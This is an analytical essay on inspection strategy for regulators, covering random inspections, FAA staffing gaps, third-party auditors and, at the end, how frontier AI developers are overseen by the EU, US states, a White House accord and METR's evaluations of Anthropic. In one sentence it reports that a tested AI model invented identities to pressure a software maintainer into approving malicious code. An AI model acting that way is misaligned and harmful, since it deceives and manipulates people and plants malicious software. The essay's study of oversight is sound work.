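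The Chilean hake ban allowed a direct test of whether unpredictable inspections work better. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak studied groups of fish sellers who travel between markets together. They randomly assigned 39 groups to visits on a regular timetable and 44 to visits on days that changed from week to week. Researchers posing as shoppers then tried to buy hake. Predictable visits cut the share of stalls selling it by 6 percentage points, though this effect could be due to chance, and unpredictable visits cut it by 19 points. The difference between the two effects is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). The unpredictable visits cost more because inspectors had to be on call for longer.

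Besides the timetable, sellers learned what inspectors missed. Some hid hake in coolers behind the stall, and others put fresh fish on ice and said they had caught it in August, which inspectors tended to let pass. Sales fell by 7 percentage points in groups with frequent visits and by 16 in those with fewer visits. That difference may be due to chance, but Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think frequent visits taught sellers sooner what inspectors missed. An inspectorate that varies its dates should therefore also vary what it checks.

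### Random extra inspections in Gujarat

In Chile, the day of a visit was random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, instead randomly chose which factories in the Indian state of Gujarat got extra visits. They worked with the state's pollution control board, which had too few inspectors to meet its own minimum number of visits and used its judgement to decide where to send them.

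The experiment began in August 2009 and covered 960 heavily polluting plants. The researchers picked half at random for extra inspections, while the other half continued to get only the visits that officials chose to make. Each plant picked was guaranteed one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials. Before the experiment, plants had averaged about 1.2 visits a year. Some plants were also in a separate experiment on private auditors, and the researchers balanced these plants across the two halves.

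Officials who decided on punishments did not know which reports came from plants in the extra-inspection group, so they could not treat those plants differently.

Doubling the inspections achieved little. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) gives results for plants that had not also received a reminder letter. At the end of the experiment, 59.5% of pollution readings at the comparison plants were within the legal limit, and the share was 2.5 percentage points higher at plants with extra inspections. Average pollution was lower by less than 2% of a standard deviation, a difference far too small to distinguish from zero. Across the whole experiment, the rise in compliance was only weakly significant. The share of readings within the legal limit rose, but the share within multiples of that limit did not, which suggests that plants slightly over the limit reduced their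 pollution while the worst polluters continued as before.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. Random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than inspections of plants officials chose, and the board saved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for serious cases. A higher chance of inspection also deters little if an ordinary visit rarely leads to a penalty, and at each point where the board could have taken a case further, it left the plant alone 83% of the time.

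The researchers modelled how the board picks plants to inspect and how plants respond, to separate the effect of more visits from the effect of choosing plants at random. They estimate that half the plants would normally get less than one visit a year, while those the board expects to be dirtiest might get ten. In the model, visits chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

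That is strong support for letting inspectors use what they know, but the threefold figure comes from a simulation. The experiment added random visits to those inspectors chose, rather than comparing equal numbers of each. It also concerns a regulator whose staff were trying to cut pollution. J-PAL notes the usual argument for fixed rules, that officials with discretion may pursue their own goals. Where inspectors take bribes or avoid powerful firms, their judgement could produce worse results than random selection.

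Duflo and colleagues also found that the board knew little about how much each plant polluted, so its choices could have been much better. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of China's introduction of air monitors, found that real-time readings led officials to act against more firms and choose them better, and that pollution fell.

The evidence from Chile and Gujarat supports different uses of chance. Inspectors often know something about which firms are dangerous, and choosing firms at random wastes that knowledge. But inspectors gain nothing from letting a firm know when they will come. A sensible default is to choose most firms using judgement and risk scores, and to set the inspection dates at random.

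### Why some visits must go to firms that look safe

Random visits to low-scoring firms give regulators data to test a risk score and improve it. Suppose a risk score flags 100 of 1,000 firms, and inspectors visit only those 100 and find serious faults at 30. If the regulator updates the score with these results, it will be better at distinguishing between flagged firms, but the regulator will have no new information about the other 900.

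Suppose inspectors also visit 45 of the 900 firms at random and find serious faults at three. Each firm had a 5% chance of a visit, so each one visited represents 20, and the regulator would estimate that about 60 of the 900 have serious faults. Two-thirds of all faulty firms would then be among those scored as safe. With only 45 visits, the estimate is rough, and the true number could be from about 12 to 160.

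Inspectors found faults at 33 of the 145 firms they visited (23%), but after weighting for each firm's chance of a visit, the estimate for the whole industry is 90 in 1,000 (9%). The regulator therefore has to record that chance for every firm. It can't do this for visits that inspectors choose on a hunch, so it should keep those results separate when it tests the score.

Random visits can also show where inspection prevents the most harm, as OSHA's lottery did for Johnson and colleagues.

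### Dividing a year's hours

No experiment has established how much of their time regulators should give each kind of visit, so they have to start with a guess and adjust it. The table shows one possible starting split for an inspectorate with 200 firms and 10,000 hours.

| Visits | Hours | Signs of too few hours | Signs of too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 20 hours at every firm | 4,000 | Random visits keep finding faults that a basic check would catch | Inspectors postpone urgent visits to finish routine ones |
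| Risk-targeted: 90 more hours at the 40 firms with the highest scores | 3,600 | Inspectors have no time to check that firms fixed serious faults | Inspectors find no more there than on random visits |
| Random: 50 unannounced visits of 20 hours | 1,000 | The results are too sparse to test the score | Several years of results closely match the score |
| Discretionary: held back for tips, sudden changes and hunches | 1,400 | Credible tips go unexamined | Inspectors keep returning to convenient firms, or find no more than on random visits |

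The random share is small because random visits usually prevent less harm than chosen ones. If they are a third as effective, as in the Gujarat model, moving 10% of hours from chosen visits to random ones reduces the harm prevented by about 7%. That loss is worth accepting if using random visits to test the score improves targeting even modestly.

Fifty random visits a year among 200 firms give each firm about a 6% chance of a visit per quarter. By the rule from the inspection game, this deters a violation only if the fine is at least 16 times what the firm gains from it in a quarter. A regulator with smaller fines can't rely on these random visits alone to deter violations. It should also randomise the dates of its baseline visits and make those visits without notice where the law allows.

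The regulator can also compare results from the other shares with those from the random visits. If inspectors find serious faults at 12 of the 40 targeted firms and on 5 of the 50 random visits, the score is probably identifying riskier firms. If they find them at only 8 of the 40, the difference could easily be luck, and the regulator would need two or three years of similar results to be reasonably sure. The comparison is fair only if inspectors search equally hard, so it should count only the faults they find in the first 20 hours at each firm.

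If inspectors find few faults at targeted firms, those firms may have fixed their faults because they expected a visit, like the repeat offenders in Harrington's model. Before cutting the targeted share, the regulator could visit a randomly chosen half of those firms less often and see whether faults return.

Before a discretionary visit, the inspector should write down the reason for it in a sentence or two, so that a manager can later see which kinds of reason led to serious findings. Tips from employees, for example, might prove more reliable than hunches about untidy paperwork. The regulator should not let baseline inspections use up the hours reserved for discretionary visits during the year. In the last quarter, it should give any remaining hours to the firms next on the risk list.

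A regulator with only five large firms will visit all of them every year, so it doesn't need to choose firms at random. It can still randomly choose the week, the site, the records and the staff to interview, so that a firm can't prepare by tidying up the part inspectors looked at last time.

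## What to do when there are too few inspectors

A regulator with too few inspectors should lose only its least useful inspections. In the three-firm example, the best split of 1,400 hours prevented 1,400 units of harm. If the regulator loses a third of its hours and cuts each firm's share by a third, it still prevents 82% as much harm. An extra hour of inspection is then worth about $610 instead of $500, which strengthens the case for hiring. In practice, though, inspectors who run short of time often drop important work, and they may stop recording the risks that would show which work is important.

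### Plans that inspectors could not finish

In fiscal year 2003, FAA inspectors did not complete 938 of the 3,541 inspections they had planned at five large airlines under ATOS, the agency's risk-based system. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that 55% of the missed inspections were in areas where inspectors had already identified risks.

| Airline | Planned | Not done | Not done, in areas marked as risky |
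|---|---|---|---|
| United | 617 | 259 (42%) | 151 |
| Delta | 582 | 234 (40%) | 49 |
| American | 614 | 168 (27%) | 78 |
| Northwest | 834 | 147 (18%) | 108 |
| US Airways | 894 | 130 (15%) | 130 |
| Total | 3,541 | 938 (26%) | 516 |

If risky areas made up about half the plan, skipping inspections at random would produce a figure close to 55%, so the figure alone doesn't prove that inspectors chose badly. But a plan based on risk should do much better than that, and at US Airways every missed inspection was in a risky area. At another airline, inspectors checked how the airline displayed its operating certificate but didn't complete their inspections of its maintenance programme or its deferred repairs. ATOS had no way to rank inspections like these, so it couldn't direct inspectors to the urgent ones.

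Managers blamed staff shortages and a travel freeze, although FAA headquarters had told offices to restrict only administrative trips. None of the five offices used the FAA's procedure for requesting more help.

Inspectors at three of these five, like their colleagues at two of the low-cost airlines, were reluctant to identify risks because ATOS added inspections for a new risk without letting them drop others. For example, if an office can complete 74 of 100 planned inspections, recording a risk that adds five more lowers its completion rate from 74% to 70%. Leaving the risk out makes the office look better, but next year's plan then starts from a record that understates the danger. A regulator can remove this incentive by letting inspections for each new risk replace the lowest-ranked ones in the plan, and by not judging inspectors on how much of the plan they finish.

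Inspectors at one airline flagged the qualifications of repair staff as a risk after heavy turnover, but did not finish the inspections they had planned. The following year they found that staff at two maintenance bases had been approving repairs they were not qualified to approve, in two cases for ten months. More visits might not have been enough, since inspectors had already visited those bases 12 times in 2003 to check qualifications.

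Inspectors can also waste scarce hours by working at the wrong time of day. At some locations, airlines did as much as 90% of their maintenance overnight, but FAA inspectors spent about 3% of their time inspecting maintenance at night. The FAA objected that the auditors had calculated this share from all of the inspectors' available time rather than from their surveillance time, though the FAA could not measure surveillance time accurately. At one base, staff said inspectors arrived at five or six in the morning, after the night's work was finished.

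### Remote inspections at United Airlines

Under the FAA's current system, managers are told to staff the highest-ranked risks first, which addresses the worst fault of the 2003 plans. A February 2026 audit of the FAA office that oversees United's maintenance suggests that a shortage of inspectors can reduce the quality of inspections as well as disrupt the order in which they are done.

Mitch Behm, the Department of Transportation's acting inspector general, told Congress that a third of the posts were vacant in the FAA office that oversees United's maintenance (Behm 2026, in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*). Shepardson reported for Reuters that four inspectors covered United's 521 Boeing 737s, or 130 aircraft each, while three covered its 53 Boeing 767s, or 18 each. Two inspectors oversaw work on more than 2,000 engines, and one of them planned to retire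 in 2026 (Broderick, *Audit Flags Nagging FAA Maintenance Oversight Issues*). The office must also inspect 22 contractors that do essential repairs for United, but it missed eight in fiscal year 2023 and 13 in 2024 (AirlineGeeks, *Watchdog Faults FAA's Oversight of United's Maintenance Practices*).

When inspectors lack the staff or travel money to inspect on site, FAA policy requires them to postpone the inspection. But inspectors told the auditors that their managers had instructed them to do it remotely instead, according to Yamat (2026), in *After United flights roll off tarmac, lose tires*. Paddle Your Own Kanoo's *FAA Slammed in New Report That Found it Relied Upon ‘Virtual’ Inspections* (2026), a travel blog's account of the audit, reports that in 2024 the office did remotely about 40% of the inspections that were supposed to be on site. It also reports that the auditors reviewed 33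 remote inspections and found that in nearly half of them, inspectors had marked at least half the questions "not observable". The FAA meant that label for cases such as having to assess de-icing in summer.

The FAA replied that remote inspections kept surveillance going when resources were short. This is reasonable up to a point, since an inspector who answers half the questions learns more than one who cancels. But the unanswered questions are likely to be the ones that need physical observation, such as what condition a part is in or whether a mechanic follows the manual.

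The larger problem is that the FAA uses risk models to decide where to inspect next, and Behm warned that these models don't account for the added uncertainty of a remote inspection. Suppose two maintenance bases each have faults on ten of 100 checklist items. An on-site inspector finds all ten at the first base, but a remote inspector can check only 50 items at the second and finds five. A model that counts faults would rate the second base half as risky, so the FAA would send its next inspector to the first. The regulator should treat each unchecked item as unresolved and schedule an on-site visit when too many build up.

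The FAA agreed fully with five of the inspector general's six recommendations and partly with the sixth, and promised to finish its response by 31 December 2026. It plans to clarify when inspectors should postpone an inspection. The audit is evidence of weak inspection rather than of an unsafe airline, since the FAA's review of United had found no significant safety problems in October 2024.

### How fast the gap could close

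The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*, published in 2026, shows that the agency hired 338 safety inspectors in fiscal year 2025 and lost 424. The agency plans to hire 351 in 2026 and expects to lose an average of 292 a year over the next decade. If losses fall to that average in 2026, it will gain 59 inspectors that year. If they stay at 424, it will lose another 73. AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* reports that the FAA forecasts growth from 4,086 inspectors in 2025 to 4,888 in 2035, or about 1.8% a year. Even if the plan succeeds, offices like the one that oversees United will have too few inspectors for some time.

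An inspector general's report of September 2026 found that no workforce plan covers 10,808 staff in jobs the FAA classes as mission-critical or public safety, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The FAA Cannot Define Who Keeps You Alive Up There* (2026). These staff include the inspectors who check airport runways.

Banking had a similar gap for different reasons. Between 2016 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervision staff fell by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%, so assets per supervisor rose by 41%, or about 16% after inflation. Congress did not force the cut, because the Federal Reserve funds itself, mostly from interest on its investments. From 2017 its budget process stressed trade-offs between business lines, and supervision did not grow with the industry. Supervisors also cancelled examinations during the pandemic, while Silicon Valley Bank was growing rapidly.

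### Tying staff numbers to the industry's activity

A staffing formula can make it clear when a regulator is falling behind. The FAA multiplies the average time each kind of task takes by the number of those tasks it expects, and experts then adjust the result. The forecast rises as the industry grows, and legislators can see how far their budget falls short of the forecast.

The average times and task counts come from past work, so they may understate the need if the office was already short of inspectors. Suppose an office should do 1,000 inspections of ten hours each but manages only 740, 40% of them remotely in five hours each. Its records show 5,920 hours of work, although the full job needs 10,000. If the industry then grows by 5%, a formula based on those records will give about 6,200 hours when the office needs 10,500. The FAA says it examines how shortfalls change what staff do,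 which may correct part of the error. It would be safer to count the inspections that should have taken place and allow each one the time a full visit takes.

A staffing formula can also put inspectors in the wrong places. Staffing for United's 737s complied with the FAA's rules, but the inspector general still judged it insufficient. A formula based on activity will also keep funding inspections that better equipment has made unnecessary, so the regulator needs to review the list of tasks every few years. Even then, the legislature can decline to fund the number of inspectors the formula produces.

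### Charging firms for their inspection

Fees can supply money that grows with the industry, and they make the firms that create the risk pay for oversight. But the NRC, which recovers most of its budget from fees, has still lost hundreds of staff, and the Federal Reserve's staff shrank even though it did not depend on taxes. Fees solve a shortage only if the regulator is allowed to spend them on hiring and can pay enough to attract people with the right skills.

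Fees can also make a regulator depend on a few large firms. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2011), in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, reported that one bank, Washington Mutual, provided 12% to 15% of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, from 2003 to 2008. American banks can change regulators by changing their type of licence, so a strict supervisor risked losing that income. Washington Mutual failed in 2008. Its failure doesn't prove that the fees made supervision lenient, but a levy that firms can't escape by switching regulators removes this reason for leniency.

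Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which oversees workplace safety, has since 2012 charged firms for its inspectors' time only when it finds them in material breach of the law. Well-run firms pay nothing, which is fairer than a flat levy. But the regulator earns money by finding breaches. After a legal challenge, it moved disputes over the charges to an independent panel in 2017. Firms also have more reason to hide problems from inspectors who might have helped, so an industry-wide levy seems the better choice for a regulator that relies on firms to report their own faults.

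### Monitoring from a distance

United's case is evidence against replacing in-person inspection of the work with remote visits. It is weaker evidence against instruments and data feeds, which can continuously record what an inspector would see once a year. China's air monitors, for example, helped officials choose which firms to act against. Remote monitoring works best where a sensor can measure the hazard directly and the firm can't control what the sensor records.

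Limited access to company records often restricts what inspectors can do. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspectors told auditors that United Airlines would not let them open its safety management records remotely. United's staff showed them parts of the records in virtual meetings and allowed them to take notes but not screenshots. Inspectors could see more at United's premises, under supervision, but could not take records away. Airlines worry that the public could obtain records they give to the FAA through freedom of information requests. The law offers some protection against this, but many inspectors did not know about it, and the FAA has agreed to train them.

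Remote checks can also help a regulator decide which sites to visit. Suppose it has 1,000 hours for 100 sites, and a full visit takes 20 hours. It could visit 50 sites and learn nothing about the rest. Or it could spend five hours on a remote check of every site and use the remaining 500 hours to visit the 25 that look worst. The second plan is better if the remote checks pick out the bad sites reasonably well, and worse if the serious faults are ones that only a visitor would notice. Using a few of the 25 visits on randomly chosen sites would show which is the case.

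### Delegating checks to company employees

The FAA relies on designees, private people and organisations that act on its behalf. They range from doctors who examine pilots to departments inside aircraft manufacturers. At the end of 2025 it had 8,452 of them, about two for every inspector. The FAA would need far more staff to do their work itself, and company engineers often know a design better than any official.

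Employees who act for the regulator also work for the firm they are checking. Delegation can prevent the regulator's own experts from learning of a dangerous design, as the 737 MAX showed. The FAA has since revised its rules to strengthen its oversight of these employees and deal with managers who interfere with them. Overseeing the employees takes inspectors' time, so delegation saves fewer hours than it appears to.

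In September 2025 the FAA tried a more cautious form of delegation. It had stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022. It now let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch production. It can also compare the results, and if it finds many more faults in its weeks than Boeing's staff find in theirs, it has good reason to take the work back.

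### Making third-party auditors independent

Private auditors can add many hours of inspection at no cost to the regulator. But the audited firm usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client.

Gujarat ran such a system for its most polluting plants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative at 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013), in an experiment that overlapped with their study of extra inspections. For a random half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other staff remeasured pollution at some of these plants to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

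Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Doubling the number of government inspections reduced pollution by less than a tenth as much.

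The experiment tested the changes together, so it is hard to tell how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Those measurements take some of the regulator's own time, but if the regulator repeats only 10% of readings at random, an auditor who falsifies 20 of them has an 88% chance of being caught at least once. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random in 2015.

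The result may not carry over to every industry. Anyone with the right equipment can repeat a pollution reading, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether an airline manages its risks well. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors who don't depend on the same few firms for other work. And in Gujarat the auditors' reports went to a regulator that could close a plant. Honest reports would probably have had less effect if plants had not feared the regulator's response.

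### Limiting growth until oversight catches up

These remedies are all meant to increase the supply of inspection. A regulator can also hold down demand for it by limiting how fast a firm expands, as the FAA did too late with ValuJet.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing's workers had removed the panel during production and refitted it without its four bolts. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its workers, and listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor. Later in January 2024, the FAA capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month until it was satisfied that Boeing had fixed its quality control. It also put more inspectors in Boeing's factories.

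In October 2025, after inspectors had reviewed the production lines, the FAA raised the cap to 42 a month. The episode shows that a regulator can impose a cap on a very large company and ease it in steps. It is weaker evidence that the cap made production safer, because for more than a year Boeing built fewer planes than the cap allowed. In 2024 its 737 deliveries totaled 265, or about 22 a month, partly because it had slowed production to fix its problems and partly because of a seven-week strike.

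Oversight did not clearly catch up either. The FAA had 57 non-supervisory inspectors for the manufacture of large aircraft at the end of fiscal year 2025 and forecast that it would need 53 in each of the next two years. With 53 inspectors and production of 42 737s a month, there would be 19% more 737s per inspector than before, though these inspectors also cover other aircraft. The FAA has updated its model for assessing manufacturers' risk when production is rising, which may help it decide where to use its inspectors.

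A cap is expensive because airlines that can't get new aircraft keep flying old ones, and suppliers lose work they had planned for. The FAA used a milder version at United in 2024. It required the airline to get approval before adding aircraft or services, and lifted the requirement after about six months.

If a regulator caps a firm's growth because of serious faults, the firm can get the cap lifted by correcting them, which gives it a strong reason to do so. But if the regulator simply lacks inspectors, even a perfectly run firm can't end the cap, and a government that disliked an industry could hold it back by understaffing its regulator. A cap imposed for lack of inspectors should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the regulator justifies renewing it. The regulator could also let the firm expand sooner if the firm pays into a common fund for the extra inspectors, provided that it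 has no say in choosing them.

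## What inspection frontier AI developers face at the end of 2026

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. No law in the EU, Britain or the US requires officials to visit them at set intervals, so, unlike in aviation, there is no schedule that would show which visits were missed. The EU can demand documents and access to a model. California requires reports, as New York will from January 2027. Almost all other oversight depends on what the companies agree to.

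### What the EU can demand

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 contains the strongest legal powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and reduce the risks it finds. Finally, it must report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

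These duties applied from August 2025, but the Act let the Commission enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model and its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

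The Act's articles on examining models don't mention visits to premises or set a minimum number of evaluations. A developer could therefore go for years without the AI Office testing any of its models. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on funding research or promoting the use of AI, which leaves far fewer who can examine frontier developers.

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model by the time they release it, and generally to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They also agree to use outside evaluators in most cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it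 complies with the Act.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

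The developer must also send that office summaries of the risks from using its models internally, including models it has not released to the public. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't give officials the right to test models or question staff, so the state would probably need an employee to tell it that a report was wrong. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If the state had a 10% chance of catching a violation, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000, less than two hours' revenue for the smallest company covered. Bad publicity may well deter companies more than the fine does.

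New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office for frontier AI within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office's staff will specialise in these companies, but the law doesn't set up routine inspections.

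### Government testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and tries to get past their safeguards. Companies often give it access before release. Such tests can reveal behaviour that a document review would miss. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to a summary listed with Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

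The institute's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. In August 2024, under its earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

Neither body depends on the companies for its budget, but they have no legal power to demand a model or delay its release. A company unhappy with one set of results could decline to provide its next model.

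### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The accord is two pages long and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

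The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and has an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

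The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. SpaceX has replaced xAI, which it owns, on the list of companies.

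The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The standards are also internal, so an auditor may be checking a company against a test the company wrote. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

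Neither the accord nor the December list specifies who picks and pays the auditors. The word "hire" suggests that each company will do both, the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat until researchers changed it. The commitments also don't specify what makes an auditor independent, what it may see, how often it must return or whether anyone outside the company will read its report. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review in 2028.

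Some companies may do much more than this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for the evaluators Anthropic uses, including that they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But the other five signatories don't have to adopt these criteria.

### Three levels of access at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. They can see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment staff see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as the highest of three tiers.

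Evaluators in the middle tier see less but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one Anthropic report.

Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to the inspectors whom bank regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If all six METR researchers worked at Anthropic full time, at the NRC's figure of 1,481 direct hours a year each, they would supply about 8,900 hours, or around 40% of what 15 Federal Reserve staff would supply at one of the biggest banks. The difference in authority is much larger than the difference in staffing. A bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's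 access, and METR can't order Anthropic to change anything.

Companies that choose who examines them also largely determine how much they are examined. By early November 2026, METR had published at least seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models and systems that year and three of OpenAI's. It listed none devoted to Google or Meta alone. Both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Regulators can infer from these counts which companies are more open to METR, but not which are more dangerous.

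### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR's most revealing examination so far began before the October arrangement, on different terms. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters because faster progress leaves less time to notice and correct a dangerous change in the models.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR assigned staff equal to about two and a half full-time people to a single question. At the NRC's rate, that is about 800 hours, or roughly two-thirds of the yearly baseline at an American nuclear site under the July 2026 rules. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, headcount, staff surveys and the company's forecasts. Anthropic withheld a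 few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, an index combining many test scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

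Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR measured a much smaller speedup. An examiner who relied only on interviews could have badly overestimated the effect.

The assessment also let METR check Anthropic's public claims. In August, Anthropic had published a report saying that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just below two times. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up of more than two times seemed plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up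 of 1.97 times.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", which no outsider could have established from the public version alone.

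### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements and details of what might slow further acceleration. METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

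Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious argument, because if METR is right about the danger of rapid acceleration, publishing how to achieve it could increase that danger. But a company that simply wanted to protect its lead would argue the same thing, and the public can't tell which parts of the redacted evidence were dangerous to share.

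Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. A bank supervisor or nuclear inspector would not normally let a firm cancel part of an examination.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free. Donors had committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026. METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to return is therefore still under pressure, even if the company doesn't pay it.

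During the examination, METR saw much of what a supervisor would want to see but had no power to act on it. Officials with legal powers mostly have the redacted version, unless they demand more, as the AI Office could in Europe. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### When companies' own rules call for new tests

Most frontier developers have a safety framework that sets out when they will test a model and what they will do if it is dangerous. Early frameworks scheduled tests mainly by computing power and time. In 2023, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, and at least every three months. OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, called for tests at each doubling. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it aimed to test at each sixfold increase and after every three months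 of fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, these triggers lead to a test about every 3.6 months at OpenAI, 7.2 at Anthropic and 9.3 at Google DeepMind. If progress then doubles in speed, to a hundredfold a year, all three intervals halve without anyone changing the rules. Calendar rules don't adjust like this, and neither do counts of raw operations, such as those in the EU and California laws. Raw operations measure training compute, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. But the company has to estimate effective compute, using information that outsiders rarely see.

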